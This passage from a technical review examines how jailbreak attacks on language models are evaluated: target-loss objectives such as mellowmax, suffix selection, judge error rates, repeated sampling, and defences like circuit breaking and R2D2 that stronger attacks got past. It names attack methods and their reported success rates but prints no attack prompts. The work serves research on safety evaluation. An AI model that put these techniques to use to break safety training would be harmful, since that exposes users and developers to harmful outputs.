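*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports the same problem for an attack that randomly changes the suffix to raise the probability of "Sure" as the first word of the reply. Even when the reply began with "Sure", the judge often found nothing harmful in the rest. When the researchers tried suffixes of different lengths on Gemma-7B, the length that succeeded least often did not have the worst average score for "Sure".

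### How one token can spoil a low average

The table compares two invented suffixes for a target of twenty tokens. For one, nearly all of the loss is on the target's first token, and for the other, the loss is spread evenly across all twenty.

| | Uneven suffix | Even suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first token | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| Loss on each of the other 19 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Average loss | 0.17 | 0.25 |
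| Probability of the first token | 5% | 78% |
| Probability of the whole target | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Does greedy decoding produce the target? | almost certainly not | yes |

With the uneven suffix, the first target token has a probability of 5%, so greedy decoding would pick it only if no other token were more likely. But a chat model usually gives one first word a much higher probability than the rest.

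If the software instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the uneven suffix produces the exact target five times as often as the even one, as its lower summed loss implies. The uneven suffix may still be the worse attack, because 78% of replies to the even suffix begin with the target's first word, and many of those could comply with different wording.

Liao and Sun (2024, *AmpleGCG*) found the uneven pattern in real attacks. From GCG runs on Llama-2, they took suffixes that failed despite a low loss, and ranked each target token by probability against the whole vocabulary. From the second position on, the target token was at or near the top. At the first position it ranked much lower, and the model was more likely to open with a refusal. They do not report these rankings for low-loss suffixes that succeeded, so their results cannot show how well the first token separates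 successes from failures.

### Objectives that weight the worst token

To force an exact string under greedy decoding, an attack could minimise the largest token loss instead of the average. Straznickas and colleagues used a smoother version called mellowmax. With $\ell_i$ as the loss on the $i$-th target token, it is

$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_H) = \frac{1}{\omega}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right)$$

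The setting $\omega$ controls how much the worst tokens count. As $\omega$ approaches zero, mellowmax approaches the average, and as $\omega$ grows, it approaches the largest loss. For the two invented suffixes it gives:

| $\omega$ | Uneven suffix | Even suffix |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (the average) | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 0.25 |
| very large (the worst token) | 3.00 | 0.25 |

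Once $\omega$ is above about 0.3, mellowmax prefers the even suffix. It also changes which tokens the search works on. The slope of mellowmax with respect to one token's loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{mm}_\omega}{\partial \ell_i} = \frac{e^{\omega \ell_i}}{\sum_k e^{\omega \ell_k}}$$

The average gives each of the twenty tokens 5% of the weight. With $\omega = 1$, the first token of the uneven suffix gets 51%, so swaps that make it more probable count for much more.

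Mellowmax also gives a looser condition for the greedy-decoding guarantee. The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term, so

$$\max_i \ell_i \;\le\; \mathrm{mm}_\omega + \frac{\ln H}{\omega}$$

If the right-hand side is below $\ln 2$, so is every token loss. For twenty tokens and $\omega = 10$, a mellowmax below 0.39 guarantees this, while an average loss would have to be below 0.035.

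The contest team compared the ordinary loss with mellowmax in GCG on 80 target strings, starting from four different inputs for each and stopping after 50 steps. Fewer than one run in eight produced its string with the ordinary loss, compared with more than one in five with mellowmax. The team acknowledges that any unusual objective might have had an advantage, because the organisers had trained the models to resist standard attacks such as GCG. A run succeeded if the model produced the string, so the test did not measure whether a harmful answer would follow.

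### Extra weight on the first tokens

*Don't Say No* puts more weight on the start of the target. Its weight for token $i$ is

$$c_i = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\!\left(\frac{i}{H}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right)$$

which falls from almost 1 at the first token to 0.5 at the last. As printed, the formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight before taking the logarithm:

$$-\log \prod_{i=1}^{H} c_i\,p_i = L_{\text{sum}} - \sum_{i=1}^{H} \log c_i$$

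The last sum depends only on the target's length, so it adds the same constant for every suffix and cannot change which suffix has the lowest loss.

The researchers may have meant to multiply the losses instead. The weighted average for the uneven suffix would then be 0.20, still below the even suffix's 0.25, because weights that vary only by a factor of two differ too little to reverse the order.

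Liao and Sun also tried giving the first few tokens more weight. They report, without figures, that low-loss suffixes still failed for the same reason. *Claudini* reimplemented DeGCG, an attack that alternates between the loss on the first token and the loss on the whole target. DeGCG did worse than ordinary GCG on random strings, but the first word of a random string doesn't determine whether the model complies or refuses.

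### Within a run

As an attack runs, its loss usually falls. In Xiao's plot of an ordinary GCG run, the loss fell steadily, but the success rate stayed low for a long time and then rose in irregular bursts.

Greedy decoding could cause some of this, because the reply changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. Suppose the first target token starts with a loss of 3.0. Lowering the loss to 1.0 raises the token's probability from 5% to 37%, but the reply still opens with a refusal word if that word has a probability of 50%. Lowering the loss to 0.6 raises the target token's probability to 55%, and the reply then opens with it. Lowering the loss further doesn't change the first token.

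The same mechanism could explain why success levelled off after about step 350 while the losses of GCG and GJO kept falling. In Xiao's experiments, the loss covered only the first two target tokens. Once the model produces both, lowering the loss further cannot improve the opening, although changes to the suffix can still affect the rest of the reply.

The loss on the target sentence can even rise while an attack is succeeding, as it did in the REINFORCE attack after the model began to comply in its own words.

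*Don't Say No* tracked a 500-step GCG run and found that the most successful suffix did not have the lowest loss. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of requests on which each of 50 suffixes worked. With so many suffixes, the most successful one could easily differ from the one with the lowest loss even if lower loss usually helped. The paper doesn't give a correlation between loss and success, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

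### Between suffixes

An attacker who has generated many suffixes for one request has to choose which to use, and GCG's usual rule is to take the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun tested this rule on Llama-2 by plotting the loss of every suffix that GCG measured for one randomly chosen request. A lower loss did improve the odds of success, but many suffixes with a higher loss succeeded and some with a low loss failed.

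In a test of 30 requests, the lowest-loss suffix worked on 20%, while at least one of the measured suffixes worked on 77%. On Vicuna, which is easier to attack, the two figures were 93% and 100%, so the choice of suffix mattered much less.

The gap on Llama-2 makes loss look like a worse predictor than it is, because it compares one suffix chosen by loss with about 192,000 attempts. A fairer comparison is with one suffix drawn at random from the run. On the requests where at least one suffix worked, about 12,300 worked on average, or 6% of those measured. A random suffix would therefore have succeeded about 5% of the time across all 30 requests. Choosing by loss succeeded about four times as often, but still failed on most of the requests where some suffix worked.

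Part of that advantage arises because the lowest-loss suffix usually comes from the end of the run, while a random draw includes suffixes from the beginning, before the search had made much progress.

A second experiment gives a similar result. Liao and Sun optimised one suffix for 25 requests at once and saved the suffixes with the lowest loss along the way. They then tested all 257 on 100 new requests. The suffix with the lowest loss worked on 39% of the requests, and an average one worked on about 11%. For 94% of the requests, at least one of the 257 suffixes worked.

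Trying every suffix makes a false success more likely, since a request counts as solved if the judge wrongly labels even one reply as harmful. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of the successes on Llama-2, because thousands of suffixes usually worked on the same request.

Better selection cannot make an attack succeed if the search never found a working suffix. When Liao and Sun collected suffixes for a larger set of 445 requests, they set aside 127 for which no sampled suffix worked against Llama-2.

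*Don't Say No* makes a narrower comparison among the 50 suffixes from the last step of its run. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful, whether success was judged by a list of refusal phrases or by HarmBench's model. But the candidates in one GCG step each differ from their common parent by only one token, so their losses and success rates may be very close, and chance could determine which ranks first.

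With the paper's new loss, the suffix with the lowest loss in the last step was also the most successful. The researchers attribute this to the extra weight the loss puts on early tokens. However, the loss also penalises refusal phrases, which alone could explain the improvement.

### What an average over requests hides

When one suffix has to work on many requests, its average loss can be low even if the attack has made no progress on some of them. The table shows the summed losses of two invented suffixes on four requests.

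| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suffix | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| Second suffix | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.78 |

The first suffix has the lower average loss, but it guarantees the target sentence on only two requests, where its loss is below $\ln 2$, while the second guarantees it on three. Reducing the loss on an easy request from 0.60 to 0.01 lowers the average a lot but does not change the opening of the greedy reply.

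Xiao and colleagues correct for this with a score that gives extra weight to the hardest requests. The two columns below show how much this matters on Llama-2. In both, Xiao and colleagues used the new score to decide which short runs to continue, and only their method of choosing the final suffix differed.

| Attack | Final suffix chosen by average loss | Final suffix chosen by the new score |
|---|---|---|
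| GCG | 55.0% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 51.8% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 76.8% | 82.7% |

The new score uses only the target losses on the 20 requests used for optimisation, with no judge or generated replies. The target losses therefore contained useful information that the plain average does not capture, at least for these attacks on this model.

### Between methods

Xiao's comparison showed that a method that reaches a lower loss than other methods does not always produce more jailbreaks, and *Claudini* gives a clearer example.

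*Claudini* tested five attack methods on a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. The training loss comes from a single harmful request. The held-out figures come from running each method afresh on 40 other requests, with a new suffix for each. They therefore measure whether the method works on new requests, not whether a finished suffix does.

| Method | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out success |
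|---|---|---|---|
| *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples* | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Momentum | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| TAO-Attack | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| Claude-designed, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Claude-designed, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The three published attacks had training losses of 0.01 to 0.03 but succeeded on 30% to 48% of the held-out requests, and the one with the lowest loss succeeded least often. The two Claude-designed methods had much higher training losses and succeeded on 75% and 80%.

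The five methods rank in the same order by held-out loss as by success rate. Low loss was therefore probably not useless as a predictor of success. More likely, the training request was unrepresentative, since a method can do very well on one request and badly on most others.

The perfect ranking is limited evidence that lower loss predicts success. The researchers measured the held-out loss and the success rate on the same 40 requests, so a method's failures could raise its average loss and lower its success rate together. An average loss of 0.91 could also come from many requests with almost no loss and others with high loss. Loss and success are also more likely to agree on this task, because an attack needs only a wrong verdict from the classifier, not a long harmful answer after it.

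The sample is also small. The difference between 75% and 80% is two requests, and the difference between 40% and 48% is three. For each of the two Claude runs, the researchers listed the version with the highest success rate, which favours those methods. An appendix gives the first-run method a success rate of 40% instead of 75%. If 40% were correct, that method would have a much lower held-out loss than *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples* but a lower success rate, and the ranking by loss would no longer perfectly match the ranking by success.

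The published losses do not show how often the model was certain to produce the target. If they are averages per token, as the losses on random strings almost certainly are, the model is certain to produce the target only when the loss is under a limit that is lower than 0.69 and depends on the target's length. Even if the limit for each request were known, a mean loss over 40 requests would not show how many of them met it.

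### Between models

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the target loss without gradients or meaningless suffixes. One language model writes readable prompts, which the researchers sort by the attacked model's loss on the target sentence. A second model explains what the low-loss prompts do better, and a third uses the explanation to revise the instructions for the next round. The researchers tested the attack on 50 HarmBench requests.

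A high loss can make a model seem almost immune to an attack that often succeeds. A version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist jailbreaks had a far higher loss than the ordinary Llama-3-8B throughout the attack. Yet the attack succeeded on 44% of requests to the hardened model, compared with 88% for the ordinary one. When it succeeded, the hardened model's replies did not begin with the target sentence, and in some the model refused before complying.

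On R2D2, another model trained to resist attacks, the loss fell to zero and the attack succeeded on every request. In these examples, the model with the higher loss was harder to jailbreak, but the size of the loss did not show how much harder. Part of the difference may arise because a model is more likely to use other wording, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

Biswas and colleagues' results on Llama-2 and Mistral suggest that similar losses can also come with very different success rates, although they may have measured those losses before rounding to real tokens.

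Within the hardened Llama model, the loss was more informative. Successful attempts had a lower average loss than failed ones, both at the start of the attack and at the end. The difference at the start existed before the attack had refined any prompts, so some requests were probably easier to begin with, which would give them both a lower loss and a higher chance of success. The comparison therefore does not show that lowering the loss on a particular request makes the attack more likely to succeed.

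Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this more directly in another experiment. They reversed the loss-based order of the prompts before passing them to the model that compares them, so that it treated the prompts with the highest loss as the best. The success rate fell, which is evidence that ordering the prompts by loss had steered the attack towards better ones.

A comparison with PAIR also suggests that using the loss helps. PAIR is an older attack in which a language model also writes the prompts but has no access to the loss. With the same model writing the prompts, PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests to Llama-2, and the new attack on 60%. When PAIR ran for as many rounds as the new attack, it gained only two successes after the third round. The two attacks also organise their searches differently, so the loss may not account for the whole gap.

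An attacker targeting a closed model has to rely on the loss of another model. Sabbaghi and colleagues optimised prompts on Llama-2 and sent the best one for each request to GPT-4o, where it worked on 34% of requests. Sending every prompt from the run raised this to 94%. As in Liao and Sun's experiment, the higher figure is due partly to many more attempts and partly to loss being a weak way to choose the best prompt.

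They also averaged the losses of three open models and again sent every prompt. Success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 36%, compared with 10% to 18% when they used the loss of one model. On OpenAI's o1-preview, it was 56%, compared with 6% to 30%. A prompt with a low loss on several models seems less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. On GPT-4o, however, the averaged loss led to 86% success, less than the 94% from Llama-2's loss alone.

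## What success rates and failed attacks say about a model

If an attack succeeds on 30% of requests, a better attack might also succeed on some of the other 70%, because the attacker may have stopped too early or aimed at the wrong reply. Some of the 30% may also be harmless text that a judge misread. Readers need to know how the researchers counted successes and how strong the attack was to learn anything about the model from a success rate.

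### How researchers judge a reply

The oldest rule for judging success is refusal-phrase matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". It needs little computation, but it counts jokes, gibberish and answers to a different question as successes. It can also miss real successes when a model apologises and then complies. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, phrase matching gave a success rate of 93.3%, while GPT-4o, which judged the content of the replies, gave 62.6%.

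Many researchers now use a judge model instead. One common set of instructions, StrongREJECT, asks the judge whether the reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, counted any score above 0.5 as a success. A reply with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while a 3 and a 4 give 0.625 and pass.

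They applied three counting rules to eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests each. These are the success rates for GCG, which produced one reply per request:

| Model | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge, StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 24% | 28% |

For other attacks, the counting rule changed the ranking. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic was the most successful of the eight attacks under phrase matching, at 96.0%, and the least successful under the Qwen3 judge, at 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed by hand only translated the request back into English. Neither model-based rule was always stricter. An attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story had a success rate of 0% under the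 classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge. Determining which was right would require human labels for each reply.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five attacks, including GCG and its REINFORCE version. An automated judge had flagged all of these replies as harmful, but human raters found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five of the judge's verdicts in this sample were wrong. (The paper prints the harmful and harmless percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common.)

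The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was harder than ordinary use, because one judge had already flagged every harmless reply as harmful and the subset contained few of the plain refusals that judges classify easily. But a reported success rate counts only replies that a judge has flagged, so errors on such replies matter most.

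Human ratings also depend on the definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was false. Zhu and colleagues required a complete and realistic answer when they labelled GCG replies by hand.

### How a judge's errors distort comparisons

Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of attacks truly succeed. The judge recognises a share TPR of the harmful replies (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues show that the reported success rate is then, on average,

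$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reported rate}] = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones on the first model, but 76% and 16% on the second. Comparing the reported rates can therefore be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both models.

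False positives inflate the reported success rate most when a model is hard to attack. If 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones, the reported rate is 11.6%, and about 84% of those reported successes are false positives.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. In this example the precision is 15.5%, which gives a corrected rate of 1.8%. The correction removes false positives but does not add back harmful replies the judge missed, so the result is slightly too low.

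Researchers need to measure the judge's precision separately for each attack and model, because some attacks are more likely to benefit from the judge's mistakes. The REINFORCE version of GCG optimises against a judge's score and may find text that the judge wrongly scores as a success. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with random changes to the prompt, so the judge is likely to mistake at least one harmless reply for a harmful one.

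### How long a reply, and how many

The length of the reply affects the measured success rate because a model can refuse at first and comply later, or begin to comply and never finish. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ordinary GCG succeeded on 29% of requests to Llama 3 8B when the judge saw 128 tokens of each reply and on 35% when it saw 512. With the paper's new objective, the rate rose from 66% to 73%. But Chouldechova and colleagues cite HarmBench results in which success fell as replies grew longer, and they suspect that the judge's error rate changed with length.

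The number of replies has a larger effect, because most chat software samples at random instead of using greedy decoding. If each reply has an independent chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least one reply succeeds is 63% for 100 replies and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 replies comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. In that comparison, Generation Exploitation, which samples replies under many decoding settings, had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. But the comparison used the best of 392 replies for Generation Exploitation and a single reply for GCG, so the two rates measure different things.

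Repeated sampling can jailbreak a model without changing the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B. With one reply each, none succeeded under any of the three rules. With 100 replies each, at the default setting of common software, 100% of requests succeeded by phrase matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated about 42%.

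In a similar test on the same model, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies per request with randomness set very high and found a success rate of 83%. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks had reported 88% on the same requests for the best one. But the requests were not a demanding test. Some asked about dating apps or the business model of adult websites, and 31% of all the requests succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak.

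The number of attempts can also reverse a comparison between attacks. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that the science-fiction attack succeeded on 32% of requests, while a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%. They then allowed the science-fiction attack five replies instead of one, which raised its rate to 66%, and cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, which lowered its rate to 16%. Cutting the searches also restricted which prompts the rewriting method could explore, so the number of replies does not fully explain the reversal.

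The average chance of a harmful reply is not enough to predict the success rate over more attempts. Suppose one model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time on every request, while another does so 10% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. Both have a success rate of 1% with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request, where a single harmful reply counts as success, the rates are 63% and 10%.

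Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates two kinds of repetition, namely the number $N$ of randomly altered prompts and the number $M$ of replies to each. If $p_{b,a}$ is the chance of a harmful reply to request $b$ with alteration $a$, the success rate is

$$\text{success}(N,M) = \Bigl\langle 1 - \bigl[\langle (1-p_{b,a})^M \rangle_a\bigr]^N \Bigr\rangle_b$$

where the angle brackets are averages over alterations and over requests. Biroli does not treat a request that never produced a harmful reply as safe. It enters the calculation as a censored observation, like a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. If 100 independent replies are all harmless, the chance of harm per reply could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, another 100 replies would include a harmful one about 95% of the time.

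The formula assumes that the alterations are independent, so it does not apply to GCG, where each suffix depends on the previous one. The point about censoring still applies, because a GCG run also ends at an arbitrary step.

Where researchers insert the optimised tokens can change the measured success rate. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised tokens to go before the request and found an 83% success rate on Vicuna. When they also tried the same tokens after the request and counted a success in either position, the rate rose to 99%. With suffixes optimised on Llama-2 and tested on Vicuna, also trying the other position raised the rate from 24% to 73%. Some of the gain comes from the extra attempt.

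### Why projected descent scored 87% and 29.5%

In 2024, Geisler and colleagues reported that projected descent succeeded on 87% of requests to Vicuna 1.3. In 2025, Biswas and colleagues reported 29.5% on Vicuna 1.5. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | 2024 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Vicuna 1.3 7B | Vicuna 1.5 7B |
| Implementation | By the attack's inventors | Rebuilt from their description |
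| Requests | 100, from AdvBench | 200, from AdvBench and three other sets |
| Tuning | On the same model, with half of the requests | None described for projected descent |
| Length of the attack text | Could change during the search | No such feature described |
| Budget | 60 seconds per request, about 1,700 steps | The same number of steps for every attack |
| Counted as a success | No listed refusal phrase | Two judge models agree, one with a raised threshold |

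The step size also differed. The value that Biswas and colleagues list is less than a tenth of the original one.

The choice of requests explains little of the drop, since the 2025 version succeeded on 13 of the 50 AdvBench requests, or 26%. The newer version of Vicuna and the use of a judge model don't fully explain it either. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks*, projected descent with the ordinary target loss succeeded on 87% of HarmBench requests to Vicuna 1.5, according to HarmBench's judge. That attack was stronger because it ran for 5,000 steps and changed tokens on both sides of the request.

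A faulty reimplementation of projected descent cannot be the whole explanation, because GCG also did badly in the 2025 test. It succeeded on 25.5% of requests to Vicuna 1.5, compared with 86% in the REINFORCE experiments. The 2025 test used the same strict pair of judges and a step limit for both attacks, and either the judges or the limit could have lowered both attacks' success rates. A change in judging alone can produce a gap of this size. In the GCG results from Nguyen and colleagues, changing the judging rule lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 90% to 34%.

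The fall from 87% to 29.5% is therefore not evidence that Vicuna 1.5 is more robust than Vicuna 1.3, or that projected descent is much weaker than its inventors reported. Scoring the saved replies from both experiments under both rules would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in rules.

### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack is some evidence of robustness, but how much depends on the strength of the attack. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that a working suffix exists for a request. Let $f$ be the chance that the attack finds one if it exists. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a failure that none exists is

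$$P(\text{no working suffix} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi f}$$

If $\pi$ is 50% and the attack finds 90% of existing solutions, a failure raises the probability that the request is safe from 50% to 91%. If the attack finds only 11%, the probability rises to 53%, so the failure is almost uninformative. Carlini and colleagues' text attack solved 11% of the solvable test problems on GPT-2.

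Interpreting a failed attack requires knowing where it broke down. The table lists four possible causes, with invented summed losses for a relaxed attack.

| Cause | Relaxed loss | Discrete loss | Reply | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding gap | 0.10 | 3.10 | Refusal | A search that stays closer to real tokens succeeds with the same objective |
| Wrong objective | 0.10 | 0.20 | Target sentence, then nothing harmful | The same search succeeds with another objective |
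| Weak search | 3.00 | 3.10 | Refusal | A longer or different search succeeds with the same objective |
| Robust model | 3.00 | 3.10 | Refusal | Strong attacks of several kinds keep failing as compute increases |

A weak search and a robust model produce the same measurements, so researchers can't tell from the loss which one made an attack fail. Repeated failures can't prove that the model is robust, and finding even one suffix that works proves that the search was at fault. Researchers can estimate how good a search is by running it on problems they already know are solvable, as Carlini and colleagues did.

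The loss can also stay high because the attack optimises for the wrong target text. A developer may have trained the model to avoid openings such as "Sure, here is" without preventing harmful answers that begin differently. The loss on that opening then stays high, even though an attack with a different target could find a suffix that produces a harmful answer.

Tan and colleagues found a 4% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, but their search may also have been too short. It evaluated about 20,000 candidates per request, while HarmBench's standard version of GCG evaluates 256,000.

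### A defence that fell to a different objective

Circuit breaking is a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks* tests a version of Llama 3 8B with this defence, using GCG with two different objectives. The success rates are:

| Objective | Ordinary Llama 3 | With circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Target loss | 35% | 2% |
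| Expected score of the model's replies | 73% | 23% |
| Expected score, with better starting replies | not tested | 50% of a subset |

The attack succeeded on about four of 200 requests when it used the usual target loss, and on about 46 when it used the expected score. Working suffixes therefore existed for dozens of requests on which the target-loss attack had failed, and anyone who ran only that attack would have concluded that the defence was nearly perfect.

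Most of the added successes probably come from the objective, since both attacks proposed token swaps in the same way. The new attack also used more computation per step and checked the model's replies during the run, which may have contributed. A better target sentence helped by itself, as GCG reached a 14% success rate when it kept the target loss but used openings from AdvPrefix.

For the 50% result, the researchers started each attack from a harmful reply they had already obtained from the undefended Llama 3. They had such replies only for requests on which an attack on that model had succeeded, and those requests are probably easier. If these were the 73% of requests on which the expected-score attack succeeded, success on half of them would amount to about 37% of all requests, still well above 23%.

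Judge errors may have inflated these figures, as in the attacks on undefended models. The defended model also often began to stutter late in its replies, which is unusual text for a judge to grade.

The defence cut the success rate of the weaker attack, which used the target loss, by 94%, from 35% to 2%, making its protection look almost complete. It still helped against the stronger attack, which used the expected score, but cut the rate by only 68%, from 73% to 23%.

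### R2D2 and gradient masking

R2D2 is a version of the open model Zephyr 7B trained to resist token-level attacks such as GCG. Hu and colleagues compared attacks on R2D2 and on an ordinary Zephyr model, using 200 HarmBench requests. They ran ADC with a final GCG search themselves and took the other figures from HarmBench.

| Attack | What it changes | Ordinary Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Tokens | 90.5% | 0.0% |
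| AutoPrompt | Tokens | 79.5% | 0.0% |
| ADC with a final GCG search | Tokens | 100% | 26.5% |
| AutoDAN | Readable text | 97.3% | 10.5% |
| PAIR | Readable text | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | Readable text | 83.0% | 76.5% |

ADC found working suffixes for 53 requests on which GCG had failed. Both attacks minimise a target loss, so GCG probably failed on those requests because of its search. Some of ADC's advantage may also come from using several starting points, which gave it more chances.

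PAIR and TAP, two similar attacks that use no gradients, did much better than any token attack, and the defence reduced their success far less. When attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, one possible reason is gradient masking. A defence masks the gradient when it makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model.

A simple image classifier shows how this works. Suppose that it computes a score for each of two labels, and the correct label leads by $m$. The usual attack lowers the log-probability of the correct label, whose slope with respect to $m$ is

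$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

When one score leads the other by $m = 5$, the slope of the log-probability is about 0.007, which is small but usable. If a defence multiplies both scores by 100, the lead becomes 500 and the slope about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The attack then has no gradient to follow, and its success rate falls to zero. Yet the classifier is no more robust, because multiplying both scores by 100 never changes which is larger. An attacker who minimises $m$ directly, instead of the log-probability, gets a usable gradient again.

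Many defences for image classifiers, including some of those that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented, looked strong only because they were tested with weak attacks. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks* connects this history to language models and argues that testing a model with attacks that do not adapt to it overestimates its robustness.

It is less clear whether R2D2 masks its gradients. ADC, which relies on gradients, succeeded on about a quarter of the requests, so the gradients must be of some use. Hu and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the training covered token-level attacks and left the model more exposed to readable prompts. The high success rates of PAIR and TAP are consistent with both explanations.

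A direct test for gradient masking would compare the changes in loss that the gradient predicts with the measured changes, on R2D2 and on an ordinary model. Another test would replace GCG's shortlist with random tokens. If random swaps worked as well as gradient-based ones on a defended model, unlike on the ordinary Llama 3, masking would be a likely explanation.

Under either explanation, GCG's 0% success rate is weak evidence of how well R2D2 resists other attackers. Sabbaghi and colleagues later broke R2D2 with readable prompts on every request they tried.

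### The defenders' reply

Developers can object that these tests exaggerate the danger. An attacker with the model's weights, hours of computing time and unlimited attempts is much stronger than someone typing into a chat window. Geisler and colleagues say their attack does not apply directly to assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because it needs the weights.

Suffixes found on open models do not always work on other models. Biswas and colleagues' suffixes succeeded on about 20% of requests to GPT-3.5 and had only limited success on GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude. Companies can also block people who keep trying. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

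This reply does not apply to a model whose weights are public, since anyone can run white-box attacks on it with no limit on attempts. It is also weaker for closed models than the results from Biswas and colleagues suggest. Hu and colleagues optimised suffixes on two Vicuna models at once and report success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5 and 52% on GPT-4. Those models are old, but the results show that an attacker can sometimes succeed without the target's weights, and repeated sampling does not need them either.

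The reply is strongest as an argument about which attacker to test against. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define a threat model, including what counts as success, which requests matter and what the attacker can do, before they measure anything. A developer who worries only about outsiders with 100 attempts should test the best attack those outsiders could use. A weak white-box attack is a poor substitute, because its failure doesn't show what a strong white-box attacker or a patient outsider could achieve.

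### What an evaluation should report

To show where an attack failed, researchers should report both the relaxed and discrete losses of the same solution. For attacks like GCG, the discrete loss is enough. They should also report the target's length and whether each loss is a sum or an average. The losses should come from suffixes that pass the retokenization check.

The loss at each target position shows whether the model is still likely to refuse at the first token. Averages over tokens or requests can hide this, so the report should include the results for each request.

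Measuring success requires a written definition and a judge that was not used to guide the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the judge's error rates to be broken down by model and attack, which requires human labels for a sample of replies from each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before counting a success. If 22% of flagged replies are truly harmful and the errors are independent, a single flagged reply is probably a false positive, but there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is harmful. Errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the real benefit is probably smaller. If researchers save every reply, others can rescore them with a better judge.

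Researchers should report separate success rates for the greedy reply and the sampled replies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of replies, and testing the unchanged requests with the same settings and number of replies. Without that baseline, researchers can credit an attack with successes that repeated sampling alone would have produced.

The compute reported for an attack should include every forward and backward pass, the helper models and judges, and the runs spent on tuning. Papers should also state the limits on steps, starting points and replies, and the rules for stopping early. Success rates at several budgets are more useful than a single final rate because they show whether more effort would have helped. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, many of the remaining failures may have occurred only because the attack stopped too soon.
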